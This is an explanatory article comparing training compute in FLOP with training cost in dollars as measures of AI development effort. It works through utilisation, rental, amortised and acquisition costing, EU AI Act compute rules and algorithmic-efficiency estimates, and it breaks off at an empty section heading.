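# Training cost in dollars and training compute in FLOP as measures of AI development effort

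## What a training run consumes, and two ways to count it

Training compute and training cost both measure the effort that goes into an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while the model learns, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training cost is the money a developer spends on those computers and, by broader definitions, on the people and experiments behind the model. The price of computing links the two, but it changes over time and differs between buyers, so the measures can grow at different rates and rank developers differently.

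### Operations, chips and hours

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During a training run, a program feeds the model text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The program runs the tokens through the model to predict each next token (the forward pass). It then compares the predictions with the real text and calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. A large run repeats this cycle over trillions of tokens.

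Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding numbers, and one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes about twice as much work, so a common rule of thumb puts training at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this rule, counting only the parameters that are active for a given token. Outsiders can also apply the rule to published figures. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives 37 billion active parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens for the main stage of training. Multiplying these two figures together and then by 6 gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

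FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second, just as kilowatt-hours measure energy and kilowatts measure power. Many papers write "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the speed, which readers easily confuse.

Developers train large models on thousands of specialised chips working together, most often graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, and the main stage took 2.664 million chip-hours, a little under two months. Extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000, and tuning its answers to human preferences in the final stage took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million.

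A training run performs fewer FLOP per chip-hour than the chip's datasheet implies. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has a theoretical peak of 989 teraFLOP/s (989 trillion operations per second) when it works with 16-bit numbers. In a real run, the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and some time is lost to restarts after failures. Utilisation is the share of the theoretical peak that a run achieves. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, reports a measured 558 teraFLOP/s per H100 across its runs, or 56% utilisation. Those runs needed only 128 chips, and larger clusters have more communication to wait for. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,000 H100s. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling such systems, gives that model's training utilisation as 38% to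 43%.

Utilisation can also be lower. Beam's developers reached 21% in steady running on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and 18% when they included the slow periods after restarts. They put the B300's peak at 2,250 teraFLOP/s, so even at 18% each chip delivered 405 teraFLOP/s, slightly more than an H100 delivers at 40%. Utilisation figures are therefore only comparable between runs on the same chip at the same numerical precision.

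### From FLOP to dollars

With these units, the link between the two measures is a short piece of arithmetic:

dollars = FLOP × dollars per FLOP

dollars per FLOP = hourly chip price ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

The bracket in the second line is the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour (3,600 seconds). Dividing the hourly price by this number gives the price of one operation.

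The example below is a training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s, about thirty times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Its inputs are illustrative and don't describe any particular developer's model.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP | chosen for the example |
| Peak speed of one H100 | 989 teraFLOP/s | Nvidia's figure at 16-bit precision |
| Utilisation | 40% | assumed, within Llama 3's range |
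| Work done per chip-hour | 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP | 989 trillion × 0.40 × 3,600 |
| Chip-hours | 70.2 million | 10^26 ÷ (1.42 × 10^18) |
| Price per chip-hour | $2 | assumed |
| Cost | about $140 million | 70.2 million × $2 |

At these values a dollar buys about 7 × 10^17 FLOP. The size of the cluster doesn't affect the calculation if utilisation stays at 40%, though in practice utilisation might well change. At 40%, the run would take about 179 days on 16,384 chips and about 29 days on 100,000, but would use 70.2 million chip-hours in both cases.

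The cost is quite sensitive to the assumptions. At the 56% utilization measured in *Deep Ignorance*, the same 10^26 FLOP would take about 50 million chip-hours and cost about $100 million. The $2 price is a round number, and rental prices change. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, which would make the example run cost $119 million or $165 million. By mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals was at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which would raise the cost to $192 million. A developer that owns its chips can instead count part of their purchase price as the cost of the run, which gives a different figure.

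Outsiders can often estimate a model's training FLOP from its published size and data, then multiply by an assumed price to get a dollar figure. That figure is not an independent check on the FLOP estimate, because it includes any error in the operation count as well as errors in price and utilisation. Sometimes there is better evidence about the hardware. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the research institute Epoch AI knew more about the cluster and the dates than about the operation count, so it estimated the cost directly from 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

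### What "effort" can mean

"Effort" here can mean at least three things: the amount of computation done, the resources given up to do it, and the developer's willingness to pay.

The amount of computation in the example is 10^26 FLOP, whoever performs it and whatever they pay.

A training run uses chips, electricity and engineers' time that could have gone to other uses, and market prices roughly reflect the value of those uses. If the hourly rate for chips rises from $2 to $2.74, the example run costs $52 million more but performs the same number of operations. The rate is higher because other customers now want the chips more, so using them for this run means giving up something more valuable. The increase therefore matters when measuring what a company or society gave up for a model, but not when measuring how much training the model received.

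Willingness to pay is the most that the developer would have spent. Actual spending is only a lower bound on it, since a company that paid $140 million might have gone ahead at $500 million. The distinction matters when prices change. If the price of computing halves, a developer with a fixed budget of $140 million can train with 2 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^26, while a developer that wanted exactly 10^26 FLOP spends $70 million and keeps the rest. Today's costs alone are not enough to distinguish the two. A record of rising budgets over several years is better evidence, though still indirect.

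### How much of the work to include

A total in either dollars or FLOP depends on how much of the work it covers. The narrowest scope in common use is the final training run, which produces the released model. DeepSeek used this scope for V3. It multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour to get $5.576 million, and stated that this excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

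A wider scope covers all the work of developing one model, including trial runs, failed attempts and evaluations. In dollars, it also includes research staff pay. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. This is a 90% interval, based on evidence from a handful of models and from Meta's general infrastructure. For the example, that range gives 1.2 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly $170 million to $560 million of computing, excluding salaries.

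A company's whole research budget is an even wider measure, since it also pays for projects that never become a product and for research that benefits many later models. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Most of it went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes the same pattern at other AI companies.

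Comparing costs that differ in scope is nearly meaningless. OpenAI's $5 billion covers a year of the company's research computing, while DeepSeek's $5.576 million covers one successful training run. The first figure is about 900 times the second, but that ratio doesn't show which company trains models more cheaply.

### Why the operation count came first, and why dollars followed

The operation count became the usual measure after OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which plotted the training compute of well-known models from 2012 onwards. OpenAI found that the compute in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months and had grown more than 300,000-fold. At the pace of Moore's Law, a doubling every two years, it would have grown sevenfold over the same period.

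OpenAI favoured training compute as a measure partly because, of the three drivers of AI progress it named (algorithms, data and compute), it considered compute "unusually quantifiable". Its analysts also thought compute per model was more likely than chip speed or data-centre capacity to track how powerful the best models are. Where a paper described a model fully, they counted its operations. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by training time, peak speed and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. Neither calculation uses prices, so a model from 2012 can be compared directly with one from 2018.

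Money was nonetheless part of the explanation from the start. OpenAI attributed the trend mainly to researchers learning to spread a single run over many more chips and accepting the expense. Within two months, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, converted the trend into dollars to ask how long anyone could afford it.

Ben Cottier gave the fuller argument for counting dollars in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). Computing keeps getting cheaper, so the same number of FLOP costs less over time. Dollar cost better indicates a run's real economic cost and how much a developer is willing to spend on it. Cottier expected this information to help with forecasting, because the pace of AI development depends on economic factors as well as the difficulty of the research, and because budgets limit which developers can build the most advanced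 systems.

The arithmetic of the example also shows how the two trends must relate. Dollars equal FLOP divided by FLOP per dollar, and the second quantity is price-performance, the amount of computation that a dollar buys. It follows that

growth in spending = growth in compute ÷ growth in price-performance

where each term is a yearly multiple. In orders of magnitude (factors of ten) the division becomes a subtraction. Epoch AI's 2023 analysis offers a check. Compute had grown by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year between 2010 and 2022 and chip price-performance by 0.12, which implies 0.58 for spending. Cottier's direct estimate from 124 systems was 0.51, with a 90% interval of 0.45 to 0.57. The small gap is unsurprising, since the compute trend came from a different set of 98 systems.

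More recent figures fit about as well. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Dividing the first by the second implies that training costs grow 3.4-fold a year, and the published rate is 3.5-fold. The agreement is partly luck, because the periods differ slightly (the compute trend starts in 2020 and the price trend in 2023).

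Training cost exactly equals training compute divided by price-performance only when price-performance means operations actually performed per dollar spent. Chip statistics usually give peak speed per dollar of purchase price. If a developer's utilisation fell from 40% to 20%, the same run would cost twice as much, but those statistics would not change.

At the November 2026 growth rates, the example run of 10^26 FLOP costing $140 million would grow in a year to 5 × 10^26 FLOP costing about $470 million. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth in compute comes from larger budgets and one quarter from cheaper computing. A developer that kept its budget at $140 million would still get 49% more training compute.

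## What a count of operations includes and leaves out

The example run assumes a known total of 10^26 FLOP. Developers rarely publish this figure, so outsiders have to estimate it, either from the model and its training data or from the chips and how long they ran.

### Two ways to estimate the count

The first method is the rule of thumb applied earlier to DeepSeek-V3:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

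The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should apply the European Union's AI Act, including how to count compute. In one worked example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

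Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of AI models, estimates the training compute of ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020, from the chip time used. OpenAI had reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak of 125 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. If the chips averaged 30% of that peak, as the page assumes, training took 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Epoch AI prefers the first method where it has the details, because the second usually requires guessing utilisation. Large runs typically achieve 30% to 50%, so a guess at the wrong end of that range can make the total wrong by a factor of 1.7. Measured values are scarce, and only 22 models in Epoch AI's *Training compute decomposition* had any utilisation estimate. The definition of an operation also varies, because chips often do a multiplication and an addition in one fused step, which some papers count as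 one operation and Epoch AI counts as two.

Epoch AI sorts its compute estimates into three grades, each with a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because the evidence on the model's hardware and training time is second-hand. If the example's 10^26 FLOP were an outsider's confident estimate, the 90% interval would run from 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the cost from $47 million to $420 million. Developers can estimate much more accurately from their own records, and the Commission asks them for estimates within 30%.

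Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* notes that the developers of several models gave too little information for a direct estimate by either method. The compute for such a model can instead be estimated by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. Because this estimate is inferred from performance, it can't serve as evidence of how compute affects performance, and Epoch AI advises leaving such models out of that kind of analysis.

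Outsiders also have less information about training compute than they did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found training compute among the topics on which they disclosed least. The average overall transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index had changed its criteria and added companies, which may explain part of the fall, but some companies clearly disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, gave a figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and none in 2025. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes the entire industry as opaque about training compute and notes that Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also says that frontier developers are disclosing less. Exceptions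 include DeepSeek with V3 and the developers of Beam in 2026.

### Whether a FLOP is a constant unit

A computer stores each number in a fixed quantity of bits (binary digits). A 32-bit number holds about seven significant decimal digits, and a 16-bit number holds roughly three. An 8-bit format can represent at most 256 different values, and a 4-bit format only 16. Using fewer bits means more rounding, which neural networks tolerate well as long as developers keep the steps most sensitive to it, such as adding up many tiny parameter changes, at higher precision.

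Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data traffic, so a chip can process more of them per second. This is why one chip has several peak speeds. The V100 reaches about 14 to 16 teraFLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and 125 with 16-bit numbers, partly because it has dedicated circuits for multiplying 16-bit matrices. The H100's peak speed doubles from 989 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits to 1,979 at 8 bits. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also have a 4-bit mode.

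Measured hardware progress can depend heavily on the number format. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared two Nvidia chips in CSET's *AI and Compute* (2022). At Google Cloud's prices, the A100 from 2020 gave only about 5% more 32-bit FLOP per dollar than the V100 from 2017. That figure is uncertain, because the V100 speeds they quote imply a gain of anywhere from almost zero to 18%. Yet lower precision had let Nvidia's newest chips train models two to three times faster than in 2017. At the same prices, Nvidia's peak 16-bit speeds (125 teraFLOP/s for the V100 and 312 for the A100) give the A100 2.1 times as many FLOP per dollar. Lohn and Musser warned that cutting precision too far would make models worse.

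Epoch AI and the Commission count every operation equally, whatever its format. DeepSeek-V3 shows how this can distort an estimate. DeepSeek ran most of V3's multiplications in 8-bit format on H800s, which have the same peak speeds as H100s. The main stage took 2.664 million chip-hours. Assuming 40% utilisation, the hardware method gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP at the 16-bit peak, close to the 3.3 × 10^24 from the parameter rule. At the 8-bit peak, it gives 7.6 × 10^24, more than twice the parameter-based figure.

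If the developer in the example could do the whole run in 8-bit format at 40% utilisation, it would take 35 million chip-hours and cost $70 million, but the count would still be 10^26 FLOP. That count is probably the right measure of how much training the model received, provided the model comes out equally good. However, it doesn't reflect the saving in resources, which the dollar figure does. US export rules for AI chips use a different convention, multiplying operations per second by the number of bits, so halving the bits and doubling the speed leaves a chip's rating unchanged.

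### Where the count stops

The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token fits a run in which a model trains on a fixed body of text, but much of modern training works differently. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a problem, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Developers also train on synthetic data generated by a model, and use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one.

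The Commission had to decide which of these to include because the AI Act places extra duties on developers of the largest models. For those models, the Commission counts all compute that contributes to their capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Computation | Must the developer count it? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training on text, and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples thrown away | Yes |
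| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed synthetic-data experiments | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |

The rule on discarded samples can have a large effect on the count. Generating a token takes a forward pass, about 2 FLOP per parameter, while training on it takes about 6. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. If the same model does both jobs, generation takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60. An outsider who applied the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token to the 10 remaining samples would count less than a quarter of the total. Reinforcement learning raises the same problem whenever the model learns from only a few of its attempts.

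It is harder to decide whether a distilled model's count should include the compute used to train its teacher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier language model, BERT, with about 3% of BERT's training compute. If the 10^26 FLOP model were the teacher and a student needed 3% as much compute, the student's count would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP and its training would cost about $4.2 million. A developer without access to the teacher couldn't have produced the student for that money. But a teacher may have dozens of students, and adding its full compute to each of them would count the same operations dozens of times. The Commission's exclusion is simple to apply, but it makes a distilled model look much cheaper than the work needed to produce it.

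When a cluster fails, engineers reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat the steps since then. An estimate based on chip-hours includes the lost steps, but one based on parameters and tokens doesn't. Chips may also discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again during the backward pass, which can increase the arithmetic by up to a third. The Commission lets developers leave this recomputation out of their count. Neither estimate includes abandoned runs unless someone adds them.

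### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Each whole-number generation of GPT had previously used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely broke that pattern by using less than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

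Epoch AI's explanation centers on post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. Until about September 2024, most language models received around 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. New reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning then made post-training far more productive, so a model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million and $2 million, which cuts the cost of the final run by a factor of about nine.

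OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more experiments, more specialised training data and more time than the company had, given the pressure from competitors, particularly in coding.

The ranking probably reverses if the count includes experiments. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to grow from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI infers that developing GPT-5 likely took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5. This evidence is indirect, since the budgets cover the whole company. Switching from FLOP to dollars wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because GPT-4.5 ranks higher in both units on the final run and GPT-5 probably ranks higher in both on development. Synthetic data could blur the ranking further. If a larger model writes training data for a smaller one,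 part of the larger model's compute arguably counts toward the smaller one too.

GPT-5 was also less unusual than it looks. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year, but they didn't always produce the best models, most of which used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI expected developers to return to larger runs once post-training took up a large share of total training compute, and expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

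### Equal FLOP in different years

GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks despite being trained with fewer operations. Across the field, researchers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, which reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. This effect is usually called algorithmic efficiency, and its growth rate is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. The same FLOP count therefore represents more progress towards a capable model in 2026 than in 2020.

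Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, which means it fell nearly threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about sixfold a year, with results from 1 to 50 across model families. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute used to reach each of a series of capability levels, and its 60× estimate is a weighted average of those trends.

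Trend lines for algorithmic progress often rest on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the training compute. A trend line drawn through those two models alone would show compute efficiency improving 240-million-fold per year. Distillation also inflates the trends, because a count that omits the teacher model's compute makes the student's efficiency look like algorithmic progress.

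Controlled experiments give lower figures. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), published in September on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports the most recent experiment. The experimenters combined published model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in different ways, and trained each model with up to 10^19 FLOP. They measured a gain of 1.57 times a year. Over the whole period, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The experiment left out reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and its limit of 10^19 FLOP per model is a ten-millionth of the compute used in the example run.

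That small scale may matter a great deal. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency at small scales, whereas an earlier estimate put the gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Much of the difference appears to come from improvements that help more in larger runs. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, though that is a very long extrapolation. If the pattern holds, no single factor converts old FLOP to new FLOP, because the conversion depends on the size of the run.

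Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's 2026 review of this evidence, guesses that the overall rate, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The September experiment is better controlled than any of the evidence behind that guess, but it covers the part of training that has contributed least to recent gains. Several-fold a year seems the safest estimate.

Matching the example's 10^26 FLOP model a year later would take 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP if algorithms improved at the experiment's rate, 3.3 × 10^25 at threefold a year, or 10^25 at tenfold. With chip prices unchanged, the cost would be $89 million, $47 million or $14 million, respectively. Like the FLOP figure, the dollar figure doesn't account for better algorithms, and correcting it for inflation or cheaper chips doesn't fix this. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds something similar in the price of running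 models. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, of which about threefold a year was due to better algorithms after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware.

### What leaves the count unchanged

Despite these gaps, the count is convenient because it doesn't depend on prices, chip ownership or accounting rules. The example run takes 10^26 FLOP whether the developer rents the chips or bought them years ago.

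A developer can also calculate the total from the planned number of parameters and tokens before signing a hardware contract, which makes the count practical for legislation. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can fall into the category that carries extra duties. The example run is at ten times that threshold, regardless of what it costs. A threshold in dollars would need rules for discounts, exchange rates and depreciation, and it would cover a different set of models whenever chip prices changed.

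## Three ways to price a single training run

The example run costs about $140 million if the developer rents H100s at $2 an hour. Buying the cluster would cost more than eight times as much, but an owner who charges the run only for its share of the chips' working life could put the cost at $53 million. Cottier and colleagues priced frontier training runs by acquisition cost (the up-front price of the cluster), amortised cost (the value the hardware loses during the run, plus energy) and rental cost (chip-hours multiplied by a cloud provider's price).

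### Buying the cluster

The price of a chip is only part of the price of a cluster. Each chip sits in a server, usually with seven others, alongside ordinary processors, memory and the links between the chips. More networking equipment then joins the servers together. Cottier and colleagues build up the price like this:

acquisition cost per chip = price of a single chip × 1.64 × 1.23

acquisition cost = acquisition cost per chip × number of chips

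The factor of 1.64 is the average ratio of the price of an eight-chip Nvidia server to the price of eight separate chips. This ratio could be calculated for three generations of hardware and ranged from 1.54 to 1.69. The factor of 1.23 adds the price of the network between servers, which is about 19% of a cluster's total price (1 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 1.23). Nvidia's A100, for instance, sold for $15,000 in 2020 and has a server ratio of 1.66, so each installed chip cost about $30,600.

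The example assumes an installed price of $40,000 per H100, equivalent to about $20,000 for the chip alone. The run takes 70.2 million chip-hours, so finishing in 100 days (2,400 hours) requires about 29,250 chips, which cost $1.17 billion. *MLSYSIM* puts a cluster of 1,024 H100s at $30.7 million, or about $30,000 per chip, which would lower the cost of the example's cluster to $880 million.

Acquisition cost also depends on how quickly the developer wants the model. A developer that allows 200 days instead of 100 needs half as many chips, which lowers the cost to $585 million for the same 10^26 FLOP. Acquisition cost is therefore a poor measure of how much training a model received, but it is a good measure of the barrier to entry, because a company that wants its own cluster must raise this money before training starts and may lose much of it if the project fails.

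### Charging the run for the value it uses up

After 100 days the developer still owns 29,250 working chips, but they are worth less, mainly because newer chips offer more computing per dollar. Cottier and colleagues therefore set the depreciation rate, r, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, an estimate of how fast price-performance was improving at 32-bit precision. At this rate, hardware keeps 72% of its value after one year and 52% after two. They left out breakdowns because the effect seemed small by comparison, partly because Nvidia's warranty covers failed parts.

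The calculation first finds what a chip is worth on the day training begins, then the part of that value the run uses up:

start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip ÷ exp(years since the hardware became available × r ln 10)

amortised hardware cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × r ln 10

A year has 8,760 hours, so the bracket in the second line converts chip-hours into chip-years. The term r ln 10 equals 0.322, so a chip initially loses value at a rate of 32% a year. The loss slows as the value falls, so the formula slightly overstates it. The formula has the advantage of needing only the total chip-hours, which outsiders can estimate more often than the number of chips and the length of the run separately.

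If the example's chips are new, each is worth $40,000 at the start of the run. The run uses 8,014 chip-years, and 40,000 × 8,014 × 0.322 gives about $103 million, or $1.47 per chip-hour. The exact exponential formula gives $99 million.

Energy has its own formula:

energy cost = electricity price × rated power per chip × share of rated power used × data-centre overhead × chip-hours

An eight-chip H100 server has a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip, according to Epoch AI. Cottier and colleagues assume that Nvidia hardware draws 75% of its rated power on average, and that a large technology company's data centre needs another 10% for cooling and power distribution. On these assumptions, the example run would use 74 gigawatt-hours. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the US average that Epoch AI uses in a 2026 model of data-centre costs, the electricity costs $6 million.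 This brings the amortised cost to about $110 million, of which energy is a little under 6%. Across the AI models that Cottier and colleagues studied, energy averaged 9% of the cost, while the AI chips accounted for 44%, the rest of the server 29% and the network between servers 17%.

Accountants usually use straight-line depreciation instead, which spreads the purchase price of hardware evenly over a fixed number of years. With this method, the example run's hardware cost is $107 million if the chips are depreciated over three years and $53 million if they are depreciated over six. The three-year figure is close to the study's because both methods write off about a third of a new chip's price in the first year. If the same run began two years after the chips became available, its hardware cost would be $54 million under the study's formula but still $107 million under the three-year schedule.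 In the fourth year, the hardware cost under the three-year schedule would be zero.

The depreciation rate is uncertain. Cottier and colleagues tried 0.10 and 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, which changed their cost estimates by only −15% and +10% on average. Faster depreciation means a run uses up more of a chip's value, but it also makes a chip already in service worth less when the run starts, so the two effects partly cancel. Only the first effect applies to new chips, so Epoch AI's newer rate of 0.17 orders of magnitude a year raises the example's hardware cost from $103 million to $125 million.

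Amortised cost is meant to capture the economic cost to a developer that owns its chips, but it does so only if the chips lose value at the assumed rate. The formula implies that an H100 loses 28% of its value in a year, yet H100 rental prices rose between October 2025 and October 2026. An owner who used its H100s for training during that shortage gave up rental income that the formula doesn't count. In such a market, the rental price is probably the better guide to economic cost, even for an owner.

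### Paying by the hour

Rental cost takes the least information to estimate, but the hourly price is hard to choose. Cottier and colleagues collected 90 cloud prices and matched each model to the one that best fitted its hardware, likely cloud provider and date. By default they used the hourly rate for a three-year commitment, which they judged to be closest on average to what a developer would pay, even for a shorter contract. When they asked providers for quotes, prices were negotiable and sometimes far below the public list.

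The hourly rental price covers chips, networking, electricity, and the provider's buildings and profit. A developer without its own hardware would pay this price if it could rent enough chips for only the period it needs. If it instead signed a three-year contract for 29,250 H100s at $2 an hour each, it would commit to paying about $1.5 billion, more than the price of the cluster. The $140 million rental figure therefore assumes that other work will fill the remaining time. The amortised figure similarly leaves out the cost of hours when the chips sit idle between runs.

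| Method | Cost of the example run | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition, at $40,000 per installed chip | $1.17 billion | Barrier to entry |
| Rental, at $2 per chip-hour | $140 million | Price to an outsider |
| Amortised, study's formula | $103 million, or $110 million with energy | Economic cost to an owner |
| Amortised, three years straight-line | $107 million before energy | Economic cost to an owner |
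| Amortised, six years straight-line | $53 million before energy | Economic cost to an owner |

### Similar growth, very different levels

To measure how costs had changed, Cottier and colleagues started with a database of 796 notable AI models. They narrowed it to the 276 models published between October 2015 and December 2023 that had compute estimates. They kept the 41 that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive models when they were released, and fitted an exponential trend to the cost of these models' final training runs.

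| Measure | Growth per year | 90% interval | Models with estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | 2.4 times | 2.0 to 2.9 | 41 |
| Rental | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.1 | 36 |
| Acquisition | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.0 | 40 |

These are the results as revised in February 2025. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which summarises the original version, reported 45 models and rental costs growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, so the revision changed little. The choice of models matters more. When the researchers left out models trained on Google's TPUs, whose costs they had to estimate indirectly, amortised cost grew by a factor of about three a year.

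The three measures give similar growth rates because switching between them mostly multiplies every model's cost by a similar factor. They differ much more on the cost of an individual model. The study estimates GPT-4's amortised cost at $40 million and its acquisition cost at $800 million, 20 times as much. Rental estimates were about twice the amortised ones on average. GPT-4 fits that pattern, since Stanford's 2024 AI Index used cloud rental prices and estimated its cost at more than $78 million, according to the chart site Voronoi.

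The ratio between acquisition and amortised cost depends mainly on how long the run lasts and how old the chips are. With new chips and the study's depreciation rate, a 100-day run uses up about an eleventh of the hardware's price, and a 33-day run, the median in the study's data, uses up about a thirty-fourth. Training runs have grown longer by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which should make acquisition cost grow more slowly than amortised cost. But the study's estimates don't fit this expectation. Dividing its amortised growth rate by an estimate of the growth in training time gives about 2 times a year for acquisition cost, whereas the direct estimate was 2.5. Cottier and colleagues attribute the difference to the different models behind each estimate, which suggests that the second digit of any of these growth rates is unreliable.

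Acquisition cost is the most certain of the figures for a single model because it requires only the number of chips and their price. For models trained on GPUs, the study gives it a 90% interval of half to twice the central estimate, or $400 million to $1.6 billion for GPT-4. Amortised cost also requires an estimate of chip-hours, which may be wrong by a factor of three, and its interval runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate. For GPT-4 that is $12 million to $160 million, which includes the AI Index's rental estimate.

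These methods are hard to check because developers seldom publish both the computing they used and what they paid. Cottier and colleagues found two cases. One was BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from the BigScience research collaboration, whose grant and energy records imply about $1.2 million for the final run. Their amortised estimate was $0.8 million to $0.9 million and their rental estimate was $2 million. The other was OPT-175B, for which Meta's training log gives 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental estimate for OPT-175B, $1.5 million, was closer than the amortised estimate of $0.7 million. Both methods came within a factor of three of the costs derived from these records, but neither was consistently better, and the two models were far smaller than GPT-4.

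Rental estimates can be much further off when they rely on list prices. The 2025 AI Index put Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $170 million and xAI's Grok-2 at $107 million, as Tom's Hardware reported. Epoch AI estimates their amortised costs at $50 million and $30 million, less than a third as much in each case. Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 27 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, so $170 million implies more than $6 per chip-hour and $50 million implies just under $2. The lower price is much closer to the roughly $2 that Epoch AI describes as the general industry trend in its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending.

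### Buildings, financing and data

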